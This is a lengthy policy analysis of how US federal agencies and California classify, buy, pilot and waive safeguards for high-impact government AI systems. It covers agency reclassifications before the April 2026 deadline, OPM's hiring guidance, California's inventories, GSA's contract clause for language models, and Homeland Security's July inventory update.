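Some agencies reclassified high-impact AI systems around the April 3, 2026 deadline. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Environmental Protection Agency had moved an AI-powered records management system from high-impact to not high-impact. The Department of Energy had reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

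These changes could easily be correct. Most people use Copilot to draft text and search their own files, and a records system is seldom used to decide anyone's rights. The deadline may have made officials look closely at the labels for the first time. But Energy was better prepared than most agencies to get the labels right early. It reported in its 2025 compliance plan that a working group on high-impact AI had developed a checklist for making this classification, according to FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025). The timing is also awkward, since both tools left the category just as their safeguards came due.

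Homeland Security made further changes to its AI inventory in July, three months after the deadline. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a tool called Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity, gave no justification, and erased the safeguard information it had entered, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a technology policy nonprofit, called it possibly "the most troubling entry in the set". The erasure is hard to defend even if the downgrade was right, because the old entries would have helped outsiders judge the downgrade.

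The department did explain its downgrade of the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers use when screening visa applications. It described the database as an advanced search function, although the tool also uses facial recognition to detect fraud. In the same update, the department moved one use, an airport screening tool called Answer Engine, to a higher risk level and supplied information on its safeguards. Bowman thought this showed that reclassification "can work".

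### The personnel office's guidance on hiring

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, gave agencies its own reading of the test. Scott Kupor, its director, listed four kinds of AI use in hiring that OPM considers generally not high-impact:

- drafting job announcements and related material
- supporting the evaluation of applicants, including résumé screening
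- checking files for completeness before a final job offer
- analyzing completed hiring in aggregate

In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026) called the test "functional, not formal": it depends on what supplies the justification for a decision, not merely on whether a human is involved. An official who reads an AI summary of a résumé supplies the justification if they also check the application itself and record independent reasons. If the official merely ratifies the AI's output, or rejects an applicant by restating the AI's rationale, the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

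This is a better test than many agencies applied in their inventories, and under it the fraud score would probably be high-impact. But Kupor thought that even AI that scores and ranks candidates is "typically not a principal basis" if officials can trace each score to the hiring criteria and the applicant's own answers, and then confirm it. The memorandum also includes template wording for taking a use out of the high-impact category. The official fills in the name of the tool, describes the review steps and ticks a box.

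These conditions are in tension with the purpose of the guidance. OPM wants agencies to hire within 80 days on average, and AI saves time in screening mainly by sparing someone from reading every document. Much of that saving disappears if officials examine the whole file each time, as Kupor's conditions require. If they don't, the tool belongs in the high-impact category. An office under pressure to hire quickly might well document the full review but perform a shorter one. This would be policy-practice decoupling, and it would not be visible in the completed template.

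Kupor anticipated some of this. The template provides for a new determination if audits show that the review controls "are not functioning as documented", and agencies must still follow the laws on veterans' preference, disability access and privacy. OPM described its assessments as its own views, developed in consultation with OMB, so each agency remains responsible for its own determinations. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the guidance was generally a positive step. He objected that the safeguards would not apply to AI summaries and recommendations, which would logically have a large bearing on who gets hired.

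### California's inventory of high-risk systems

The federal test depends heavily on the phrase "a principal basis". California's definition is broader. Assembly Bill 302, a 2023 law, requires an annual inventory of high-risk automated decision systems, which it defines as systems that "assist or replace" human discretionary decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. Because the definition covers tools that only assist a person, human involvement does not obviously exempt a system. The California Department of Technology's guidance for agencies, *High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Data Collection*, classifies AI as high-risk if it recommends whether to approve or deny benefits and an employee relies on the recommendation.

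The first inventory was nevertheless empty. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) records that the department surveyed 204 state agencies and found no high-risk system in use at any of the 198 that answered, including the corrections and employment departments. Yet the report gives fraud detection as an example of what automated decision systems do well.

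In *State claims there's zero high-risk AI in California government*, the nonprofit news organization CalMatters challenged that claim by pointing out that the state uses algorithms to predict whether incarcerated people will commit further crimes. In a well-known case around the end of 2020, an automated fraud detection system at the state's employment department paused unemployment benefits for 600,000 people, according to a Legislative Analyst's Office report that CalMatters cited.

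In June 2026 the state published a second inventory with six high-risk systems in use, one in development and one discontinued. These are the six in use, as described in the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory*:

| System | Agency | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Scores people's needs to plan their rehabilitation |
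| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Predicts felony arrests within three years of release to parole |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Recommends responses to parole violations and whether to end parole |
| Proctorio | California State University | Flags possible cheating in remote exams |
| Turnitin AI detection | California State University | Estimates whether a student's work came from generative AI |
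| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Employment Development Department | Ranks unemployment claims by fraud risk |

Several of these systems had been in use for some time. The corrections department had used COMPAS for at least a decade, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI*. Some were also clearly high risk. For example, a person who scores 5 on the static risk assessment cannot take part in the state's community reentry programs.

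The employment department reported that people review all of the fraud system's output and that the output is one of many factors in assessing risk. Under the federal rules, an agency could use the same facts to argue that its fraud score was not a principal basis for decisions. California's inventory includes the system because the score helps staff decide whether to ask a claimant for more information. The state's definition therefore closes a gap, but the empty first inventory shows that a broad definition achieves little if no one checks how agencies interpret it. In its guidance, the department told agencies to ask their own lawyers for help interpreting the law.

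### Who checked the answers in California

The technology department attributed the longer second list to more thorough evaluation, including meetings with agencies, but that explanation is incomplete. The department said it interviewed agencies that had reported high-risk systems, so the employment and corrections departments must have changed their answers before the meetings. Press attention may have prompted the change. The timing is consistent with this, and CalMatters had named the kinds of systems that were missing, but no official has given this as the reason.

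A CalMatters commentary (2026) reported that when its writers looked into the first inventory, they received one spreadsheet with the word "no" beside each agency. It also argued that the state has no process for verifying agencies' answers and no penalty for failing to report.

In the second round, the department asked agencies with candidate systems whether the relevant features were switched on, whether the system materially affected people and in what area of life, and how staff used the output. On the last point, it distinguished simple output used for immediate decisions from complex output that feeds into a more comprehensive review. Agencies then withdrew seven systems, and the department agreed with every withdrawal.

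Most of the reasons were convincing. The transportation department withdrew two tools that inform general traffic research, and the state's stem cell agency withdrew a cybersecurity product. The California Science Center had disabled the automated features of its camera system. The finance department withdrew a tool for analyzing legislation, and the health care access agency said its funding portal did not use AI or statistical modeling to determine eligibility. The Department of Rehabilitation's reason was less convincing. It withdrew "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling" because, it said, the system only compiles data, but the name suggests that the system also analyzes and models it.

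These checks were much better at removing systems from the inventory than at finding missing ones, even though missing systems had been the whole problem with the first inventory. An agency that answered yes had to explain its answer and could then withdraw it, but the department described no comparable interviews with the roughly 165 agencies that answered no from the start. It did let agencies add systems after the survey deadline.

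### The case for a narrow category

Agencies have a legitimate reason to keep the high-impact category small. Every use in it needs testing, an impact assessment and continued monitoring, and few people in government can do this work well. Brookings found that of the more than 56,000 technical job listings the federal government has posted since 2016, just over 1,600 mentioned AI capabilities. If these few specialists also have to assess office assistants, they will have less time to assess face recognition apps. A broad definition can easily include systems that pose little danger, as California's withdrawn traffic tools show.

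Excessive caution also causes problems. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, wrote in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that agencies had assumed that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. An employee who tries a new tool risks blame for misusing AI, while others in the agency get the benefit, so many employees do nothing. Applicants then wait longer for an answer, and some take other jobs.

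This is a good argument for a narrow category, but a weaker one for drawing the boundary at "a principal basis". Scarce reviewers should presumably go where the likely harm is greatest, and a tool's formal role in a decision is only a rough guide to that. A score that slightly influences a million benefit claims could do more damage than one that fully decides a hundred. Agencies could also reduce the burden by testing simpler tools less, without exempting influential tools from every safeguard.

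### Separating correction from avoidance

A downgrade alone is not evidence of bad faith, and the inventories rarely contain enough information to judge whether one was justified. The most direct evidence would come from observing how people decide without the AI. Kupor's conditions for screening applicants already rest on the assumption that officials would reach the same result from the source documents, which an agency could test.

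For example, the benefits agency could take a random sample of flagged applications and hide the score from half of the caseworkers. If caseworkers in the earlier example catch all the real fraud, they refuse about 99 of every 100 flagged applications when they can see the score. If they refuse 97 without it, the manager has a good case that the score is not a principal basis for refusals, although the agency should worry about why its caseworkers refuse so many honest people. If they refuse only 72, the score causes many of the refusals, regardless of how the agency has documented its role. The experiment would not settle whether the score is a principal basis for delaying payment or for choosing whom to investigate, so the agency would have to assess those decisions separately.

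Records of changes to the tool would also help. If Health and Human Services removed the prioritization function from its child safety tool, there should be a dated configuration change or a revised instruction to staff. A downgrade that follows such a change is much more credible than one where only the inventory entry changed. An agency correcting an honest mistake has little reason to delete the earlier assessment and should be able to say which fact it got wrong.

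The timing and direction of classification changes are weaker evidence, but outsiders can observe them without access to the agency's files. Honest reviews should raise the risk classification of some systems, and they should continue after a deadline has passed. A cluster of downgrades just before safeguards come due, all citing "principal basis" in a sentence or two, would suggest avoidance but not prove it, since people also catch up on postponed work before a deadline. Comparing similar tools across agencies would help distinguish avoidance from late work. If several agencies treat a résumé screener as high-impact and another does not, that agency should be able to show that its staff use the tool differently.

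## Purchases and contract terms that leave the standard out

An agency can classify an AI tool only if someone notices that the agency is getting one. M-25-22 leaves the noticing to the team handling the purchase. But an agency can get AI with a purchasing card, as a free trial, through an order on an older contract, as a new feature in software that staff already use, or under an agreement outside the federal acquisition rules. If the use is high-impact, the minimum practices apply however the agency got the tool, but without a purchase review, perhaps nobody will ask for them.

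Contract terms matter because vendors build much of what agencies run. Brookings found that contractors helped develop 72% of the fully deployed AI uses in the 2025 federal inventories, compared with roughly half of those not yet deployed. These figures cover only the entries that explain how a use was developed, about 1,600 of more than 3,600, so the true shares could be quite different.

### Small purchases and free tools

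The most detailed evidence on how AI bypasses purchase review comes from cities. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees involved in technology or purchasing in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They asked each employee to walk through an example AI purchase, then compared the answers with the cities' handbooks, policies and contract templates where they could get them. Five of the seven cities could not build AI themselves.

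In a full procurement, a city invites proposals, scores them and negotiates a contract. Employees can usually skip these steps if the price is below a threshold, which varies by city. A procurement director explained that the thresholds "triage risk" by dollar value. Price is a poor guide to the harm an AI tool could do, though it is a sensible one for office furniture. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. In another, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its vendor. Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing technology as a philanthropic gift.

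Cities differed in how much of this they could see. One IT director reported little oversight of, or even visibility into, what departments bought below the threshold. Another city sent donated tools through the same central review as everything else because a donation still comes with a contract and a scope of work.

Johnson and colleagues concluded that cities most often acquire AI outside the formal process. They may be right, but they relied on interviews, not a count of purchases. They also found participants through personal contacts, ended up with mostly large cities, and did not interview vendors or residents. The study is good evidence that these routes exist and of how they work, but weaker evidence of how common they are, and it cannot show how often federal employees acquire AI this way.

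Federal agencies can start using AI tools for very little money through OneGov, a program in which GSA negotiates government-wide prices. The program's October 2026 agreement with the AI company Anthropic gives agencies a 40% discount on usage with no minimum purchase, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. Another OneGov deal, with a small Maryland firm, discounts software licenses and pilots until September 30, 2028, as Konkel (2026) reported in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*. Because these contracts are negotiated, they are much safer than an employee's free account, but GSA negotiated the terms without knowing what each office would use the tools for.

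### Orders on existing contracts

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI acquisitions at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at GSA. Its auditors read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials responsible. They picked the 13 for variety, so the results don't generalize to all federal purchases. The agencies had signed all 44 by February 2025, two months before OMB issued M-25-22, so the review shows which problems the memorandum had to solve but not whether it solved them.

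One of the 13 was a generative AI tool that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought to help local communities write plans for reducing damage from disasters. FEMA officials told GAO that awarding a new contract would have made them miss key deadlines, so they used an existing one. This limited the AI terms they could add. They wanted to require the vendor to test the tool after the award to improve it, but could not do so under that contract. By February 2026 the tool was no longer in use.

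Orders like this will probably become more common. In July 2025 OMB directed agencies to consolidate purchasing through GSA, and the revised federal acquisition rules require agencies to use existing government-wide contracts in some cases. The terms of a purchase will therefore depend more on what GSA writes into those contracts and less on what the individual agency wants.

Cities have a similar shortcut called piggybacking, in which one government adopts a contract that another has already negotiated. Johnson and colleagues found that cities often did not renegotiate these contracts. Some of the same cities had written new AI questions for bidders and new contract language, but they never applied them to the tools they acquired this way.

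### Features that a vendor adds

GSA bought software to track the maintenance of buildings and equipment, and it came with a customer service chatbot. Officials told GAO that the vendor had offered the chatbot as an extra and that GSA had no defined requirement for one. A maintenance chatbot is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a vendor could just as easily add a feature that ranks applicants to a benefits agency's case-management software. The agency would have a potentially high-impact tool without having decided to buy one, and M-25-22 might not apply because of its exclusion for embedded AI.

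City employees said that some vendors would not let a city opt out of new AI functions, or would not stop using the city's data to train their models. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. A video-call service is easy to replace, but employees in several cities had much more trouble refusing AI features in software that the whole organization relied on.

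### Agreements outside the acquisition rules

Congress allows some agencies to use other transaction agreements, which are mostly exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the general rulebook for federal contracts. The Defense Department used them in July 2025 for deals worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. The Air Force used a partnership intermediary agreement with the nonprofit Wright Brothers Institute to support development of a chatbot for use across the department.

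Other transaction agreements can attract companies that would otherwise avoid government work because they worry about their intellectual property or don't want to set up special accounting systems. But GAO has found that these agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency. That makes them a poor fit for high-impact AI, for which OMB says agencies may need more transparency than usual. An agency can still negotiate good terms for testing and exit, but fewer standard clauses apply, so it has to come up with those terms itself.

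### What a shutdown requires from the contract

Suppose the benefits agency hears that its fraud tool is flagging too many honest applicants. The agency needs several things from the vendor to check this and, if it is true, to stop using the tool.

An agency needs to test the live system on its own cases. In the city study, vendors refused to share accuracy figures by demographic group, and often withheld training data and models. Figures are also not enough if nobody can interpret them. A privacy specialist in one city said her department asked vendors for performance metrics but did not know which values were acceptable.

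The agency needs logs of each score the tool gives, the model version that produced it, and what the caseworker did next. Without these logs, the agency could not find the people the tool had already harmed, even if it switched the tool off.

The agency needs notice when the vendor changes the model, because its tests and impact assessment describe the version it examined, and an update can invalidate them. The tool's paperwork would still be complete, so nobody would have an obvious reason to apply the duty to discontinue.

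The agency needs its data back and the right to use what the system produced. FEMA did not obtain certain data rights for another tool, which assessed disaster damage from aerial images, so it could not share the results with state and federal partners. If the benefits agency made the same mistake, it might be unable to give the scores to the office that hears appeals.

Finally, the agency needs to be able to end the contract at a price it can afford. Federal contracts usually let the government terminate for its own convenience, but it must then pay for the work done and for reasonable costs that the termination causes. Terminating for cause is cheaper, but the agency can do that only if the vendor failed to meet a requirement in the contract. Officials on Maven, a military program that uses AI to find potential targets in imagery, told GAO that they could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables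 because the early contracts had no clear requirements. They are now adding performance metrics before they award the next contracts.

The best time to get these terms is before signing, when the agency can still walk away, but that is also when it knows least about the product. Cities in the study had to sign contracts before they could use systems behind a vendor's paywall, and several employees regretted the terms once harms appeared. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor found that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

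### GSA's clause for language models

GSA has now written many of these terms into a standard clause. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered AI in general. A second draft in June narrowed the clause to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. GSA issued the final version in late September as a "class deviation", a change to its own acquisition regulation made before the formal rulemaking that will follow.

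Contracting officers must now include the clause in new contracts and may add it to existing ones. GSA also planned to include it in a November 6 update to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main catalog of pre-negotiated contracts, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley.

The table combines Will's account of the final clause with the details in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a commentary that recommends parts of the clause to private buyers.

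| What a shutdown needs | What the clause provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The government can run its own automated tests on the system as deployed | The contractor owes only "best efforts" to supply the tools |
| Logs | A summary of recorded steps, sources and access by human reviewers | It covers only what the system records |
| Notice of changes | Seven calendar days to report a change that makes the model materially worse | The clock starts when the contractor identifies the change |
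| Time to test a replacement | Access to the new model alongside the old one, for 30 days (major versions) or 15 (minor ones) | The contractor owes only "reasonable efforts" |
| Control of data | Permanent deletion at the end of the contract, with written proof | The agency must first copy anything it needs for appeals |
| Power to stop | The government can suspend use at any time | The agency decides whether to do so |
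| Low exit costs | The contractor is liable for decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Liability stops at 25% of the value of the order |

The delay in reporting could affect many applications. Suppose the fraud tool used a language model and an update made it less accurate. If the vendor took three weeks to notice and another week to report it, then at 1,000 flags a month, the worse version would have flagged more than 900 applications before the agency heard about the problem.

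Many contractors also resell a model they don't control. If the model's developer retires it, the contractor has five business days to pass on the notice and must use best efforts to provide the successor. Zava gives the example of a Claude model that Anthropic scheduled for retirement with 61 days' notice. An agency without its own tests could easily spend that time preparing them.

Under the cap on exit costs, if the agency terminates a $2 million order for cause and spends $800,000 removing the system, it can recover at most $500,000.

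The clause's biggest limitation is its scope. It does not cover a fraud score from a conventional statistical model, or a face recognition system without a language model. Many of the uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact rely on systems like these. M-25-22's contract terms still apply to these systems but do not include a right to suspend.

The clause does more about features that vendors add. The June draft exempted language models embedded in common commercial products, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, had also asked GSA to leave out AI that is incidental to a product. But the final clause covers document and productivity tools if the language model is a material feature and handles government data. It also overrides conflicting terms of service,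 including those employees accept with a click. GSA's unrequested chatbot might well fall under the clause today, but only if a contracting officer had put the clause in the contract for the maintenance software.

### Reactions to the clause

Most reactions to the final version of GSA's AI acquisitions clause were of relief. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called it a significant improvement on the drafts, according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" after GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was still concerned that the government could test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term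 the clause does not define clearly enough for her to understand.

Industry was less happy. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, saw many improvements but thought parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the government market. Palantir had earlier asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The PSC (2026), a contractors' association, wanted a phased start and lighter compliance burdens. The software industry group BSA asked GSA to revise the June draft's requirements on change notices and moving data, both of which an agency would rely on when it stops using a system.

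These objections are partly self-interested, but they have some merit. A vendor that updates its model every few weeks for thousands of customers would find it expensive to assess each change for a single customer, and small firms would find it hardest. If small firms stop bidding, agencies will have fewer alternatives when they want to leave a large vendor.

### Who pays when an agency terminates

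The phrase "unbiased AI principles" comes from a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which OMB implemented in its December 2025 memorandum M-26-04. The order requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It also requires new contracts to make the vendor pay decommissioning costs if the agency terminates because the vendor broke the contract and did not fix the problem within a reasonable period.

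This makes leaving cheaper, but the order does not require the agency to leave. It also helps only when the vendor is at fault. If the benefits agency has to switch off the fraud tool because its own staff never completed the impact assessment, the vendor has not breached the contract, and the agency will probably have to pay for the exit itself. An agency could therefore have strong rights against a vendor whose chatbot gives slanted answers, but much weaker ones when it finds it has neglected its own safeguards.

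### The case for buying quickly

Officials have good reasons to use the faster routes. Leaders at Veterans Affairs told GAO that a contract under the normal rules can take two years to award, and that approval alone can take up to a year. By then, the product may be obsolete. A senior GSA official compared today's AI market to the search engine market of the early 2000s, when an agency could have committed to AltaVista shortly before Google overtook it. Slow purchases also delay help to the public, which matters if the tool would speed up disaster planning or benefit claims.

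Small, quick purchases can make it easier to stop using a system. Maven's officials gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to larger ones. Veterans Affairs tried a tool that looked for signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses, and retired it in January 2023, before it entered production, because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify the cost. An agency that pays only for what it uses, with no minimum, loses little money by switching a system off. Small purchases cause trouble when they become permanent, because nobody goes back to negotiate the terms.

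Agencies also fail to record what they learn. FEMA officials noticed that their damage-assessment model did not reliably distinguish between types of dwellings. They told the vendor but kept no record of the problem, and FEMA continued with that vendor for another 12 months. None of the four agencies' policies required staff to collect lessons from AI purchases. GAO recommended that the agencies start collecting them, and all four agreed.

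Agencies could avoid much of this loss of control without returning to two-year procurements. If GSA negotiates testing and exit terms once, every later order on that contract can include them at little extra cost. This is a strong argument for extending its clause beyond language models. These terms would not help with free tools or card purchases. For those, three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review that applied regardless of price or contract type.

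The reviews worked better where reviewers could reject a purchase. When a vendor told an official in one of the cities that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary, she was able to turn the product down because city policy required her approval. Reviewers elsewhere asked similar questions but had no power over the final decision, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

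## Pilots, waivers and missed deadlines

Agencies labeled 445 of the 3,611 AI uses in a federal inventory as high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Veterans Affairs had 215 of them. By April 3, 2026, an agency had to have the minimum practices in place for each high-impact system, hold a waiver, run the system as a pilot, or stop using it.

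Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies began publishing their AI inventories in January, more than two months before the deadline, so a gap was not necessarily a violation yet. A system missing one answer also counts the same as a system missing all of them. Veterans Affairs added sections on the safeguards to its public inventory only around the deadline. If Brookings used the earlier version, that department could account for a large part of the 85%.

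Veterans Affairs published less detail than it had the year before. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the department might still be taking the same care without publishing it, but she had "a lot less confidence" that it was (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

Inventory fields therefore don't prove which safeguards are missing or which ones work. In February 2026, GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security's inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). That inventory included a face recognition app that immigration officers were already using, with every safeguard marked "in-progress". GAO's finding concerned the filing, not how well the systems worked. The department's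 inspector general had earlier found 66 AI uses on the internal inventory that the department had left out of public reporting without a formal justification.

### Earlier deadlines

Federal agencies were missing AI deadlines well before M-25-21. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Lawrence, Cui and Ho checked how up to 220 agencies had carried out earlier transparency requirements. Nearly half had not published an AI inventory, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. The researchers blamed the government's weak capacity to implement such mandates. In an earlier white paper, they had also suspected "a leadership vacuum".

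Agencies later became much better at filing documents. Only 12% of the agencies covered by an earlier executive order had published the AI plans it required. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, a Stanford follow-up, found that 86% of larger agencies had published compliance plans under the newer rules by October 2024. The percentages cover different groups of agencies and are not strictly comparable, but the increase is too large for this difference to explain all of it.

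The Biden administration's memo M-24-10 set December 1, 2024 as the first deadline for agencies to comply or stop using a system. Two weeks later, agencies had reported 227 uses that affected rights or safety, and 206 of them had an extension of up to a year, according to the *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) from the CIO Council, which brings together the heads of information technology at federal agencies. At most 21 of the 227, or about 9%, could therefore have been fully compliant on time. Brookings' higher count of 351 uses affecting rights or safety appears to come from a later, fuller version of the inventory.

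The Council's *AI in Action* gives a more favorable account. It says OMB granted extensions "in select cases", although nine out of ten of these uses received one. It also reports that agencies had finished impact assessments for more than 80% of these uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Both can be true because an agency needed an extension if even one practice was missing, so most of the systems with extensions must already have had an impact assessment. But only about half of the rights-impacting uses had a way for people to contest the result or opt out.

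To get an extension, an agency had to explain why it couldn't comply and how it would reduce the risks in the meantime. OMB also considered whether refusing would interrupt critical services. The process was reasonable, and it left a record because OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) instructed agencies to report extensions and waivers.

In April 2025, before those extensions ran out, OMB replaced M-24-10 and set a new deadline a year away. If the benefits agency's fraud tool had no safeguards in December 2024, the agency could have used an extension and then the new deadline to keep it running for 16 months without breaking the rule on discontinuation. At 290 wrongful refusals a month, the agency would have refused more than 4,600 honest applicants in that time.

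M-25-21 has no provision for extensions, so an agency that wasn't ready in April 2026 had no extension request to file. Unless it issued a waiver, it did not have to tell OMB what was missing or how it would protect people until the work was done.

### What agencies did by April 3, 2026

After the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Labor made the clearest claim, saying that it had no active high-risk uses out of compliance and had paused or discontinued any that fell short. Its new inventory listed one high-impact use, software that removes personal information from documents. The department's previous inventory had not given risk levels, so outsiders can't tell from the two lists whether it had stopped any high-risk uses.

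Veterans Affairs had by far the most work to do, filling in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also moved four high-impact uses out of deployment, either retiring them or returning them to the pre-deployment stage. This is probably the best evidence that the deadline changed what an agency was running, provided staff actually stopped using the tools.

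Other agencies' statements were hard to reconcile with their own inventories. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete and the monitoring as still in development. The incomplete review matters because M-25-21 requires the official who accepts the risk to see the independent reviewer's comments. The State Department had met some of the requirements for two high-impact uses but gave no information about an appeal process for either. It retired a third high-impact use, a pilot, although a spokesperson said the department had not decommissioned any AI uses.

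The Environmental Protection Agency still had one deployed high-impact use that did not meet all the requirements. It told FedScoop it was "coordinating across internal offices" to confirm the status of its systems. GSA said it had not needed to terminate anything, but its inventory did not sort uses by risk. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had found no high-impact uses.

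Some agencies, including the departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security, neither answered FedScoop nor posted an updated inventory. Justice and Homeland Security were two of the three departments with the most high-impact uses, so the public lacked up-to-date information about some of the most important systems.

Homeland Security had some excuse, because a partial government shutdown had limited its work for more than 50 days and it had also been through the 43-day shutdown in 2025. Darrell West of Brookings didn't accept this, because "people knew this deadline was coming up". Excluding both shutdowns, the department still had about nine months to work on the safeguards. Agencies had also been working on similar practices since March 2024, as Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out.

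None of the agencies in FedScoop's account named a high-impact system it had switched off because safeguards were missing, though some may have done so. A system that did not meet the rule by April was at least as likely to stay in use with an unfinished entry as to be withdrawn.

### Homeland Security's update in July

Homeland Security filled in most of the missing fields in its July update, but Anex-Ries told FedScoop that there were "pretty big questions" about what had happened since April. The department may have had the safeguards in place by the deadline and only published late, or it may have been running high-impact systems in violation of M-25-21 for up to three months. A completion date for each safeguard would have shown which was true.

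The department had also retired three high-impact tools. One was the "Hurricane Score", which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used since February 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely a noncitizen was to abscond. The second was an AI résumé screener that ICE began using in January. According to FedScoop, ICE was already scoring candidates with the screener while it was still in "pre-deployment" testing. The third tool helped the Coast Guard spot people in distress in the water.

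The duty to discontinue may have prompted these retirements, as intended, but the department didn't respond to FedScoop's questions. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the Hurricane Score was retired because it hadn't helped. The résumé screener may have become an embarrassment. NBC News had reported that an error in an AI screening tool sent ICE recruits to offices without training, though it isn't clear that this was the same tool. If the Coast Guard's tool worked and the service dropped it only because of missing paperwork, the rule may have made people less safe.

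The update included Answer Engine, the airport screening tool that the department had moved to the high-impact category. The tool went live on June 11, more than two months after the deadline, and the department marked the appeal process as not applicable. This may be allowed, because M-25-21 requires appeals only "when appropriate", but Tom Bowman, Anex-Ries's colleague, objected that the tool could lead to someone being detained or prevented from traveling.

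### Turning a deployed system into a pilot

Brookings found that nearly 60% of federal AI uses with a stated stage were in pilot or pre-deployment. Most of these labels are presumably accurate. Exempting pilots from the minimum practices is sensible in principle, because an agency learns a lot from trying a tool on a small amount of real work.

The exemption is harder to defend for a tool that is already in regular use. ICE's "License Plate Capture and Analysis" tool became operational in September 2025. In the July update, ICE changed its status back to pilot without explanation and deleted the information on its safeguards. Bowman acknowledged that the deleted information was thin, since every field had read "in-progress".

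Vought's memo, M-25-21, exempts pilots "for a proposed AI use case", but it is a stretch to call a tool proposed after months of operation. ICE may have shrunk the program to a limited trial, in which case the exemption could apply. The department's chief AI officer would then have had to certify the pilot, but the memo does not require agencies to publish these certifications. Agencies must apply the minimum practices even to genuine pilots where practicable, so the safeguard information was still relevant after the change of stage.

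Inventories can also list a system at the wrong stage of deployment. The Coast Guard's tool appeared as a pilot in January although it had been operational since September 2024. ICE listed a translation service as pre-deployment, then disclosed in July that it had been in use since June 2025, including for immigration interviews. Bowman praised the corrected entry for naming the vendor, the risks and the mitigations, but noted that the tool had been running for a full year before the public inventory listed it as in use.

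A pre-deployment label is even more convenient for an agency than a pilot label, because it needs no certification and nobody will demand that the agency discontinue a system it claims not to have started using. The same applies to the tools Veterans Affairs returned to pre-deployment. Their inventory entries can't show whether staff had stopped using them, but usage logs or vendor invoices would.

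### Why waivers are rare

FedScoop found that the Department of Energy was one of the few agencies using a waiver. The department's chief AI officer had waived the independent review of a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned, and had reported the waiver to OMB. But the department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so M-25-21 did not require the review.

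Agencies probably use few waivers because a waiver is the most demanding way to keep a non-compliant system. An official who leaves a field marked "in-progress" doesn't have to justify anything to the chief AI officer, OMB or the public. Some agencies may not have needed waivers because they had complied, but the Environmental Protection Agency and NASA had unfinished safeguards, and FedScoop reported no waiver for either.

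Agencies with no active waivers are supposed to say so publicly, but most inventories didn't mention waivers at all. Anex-Ries expected to see more waivers as agencies gained experience, and thought they could show "how risk management implementation is really going". An increase might be good news, because a waiver records which safeguard is missing, why, and who decided to go ahead without it, while an unfinished inventory entry leaves all of this unclear.

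But a waiver can last indefinitely, because M-25-21 does not limit the number of yearly renewals. If the benefits agency obtained a waiver from testing its fraud tool because a shutdown would disrupt payments, it could make the same argument the next year, and the argument would probably be stronger because staff would depend on the tool more.

### Homeland Security's power to waive its own rules

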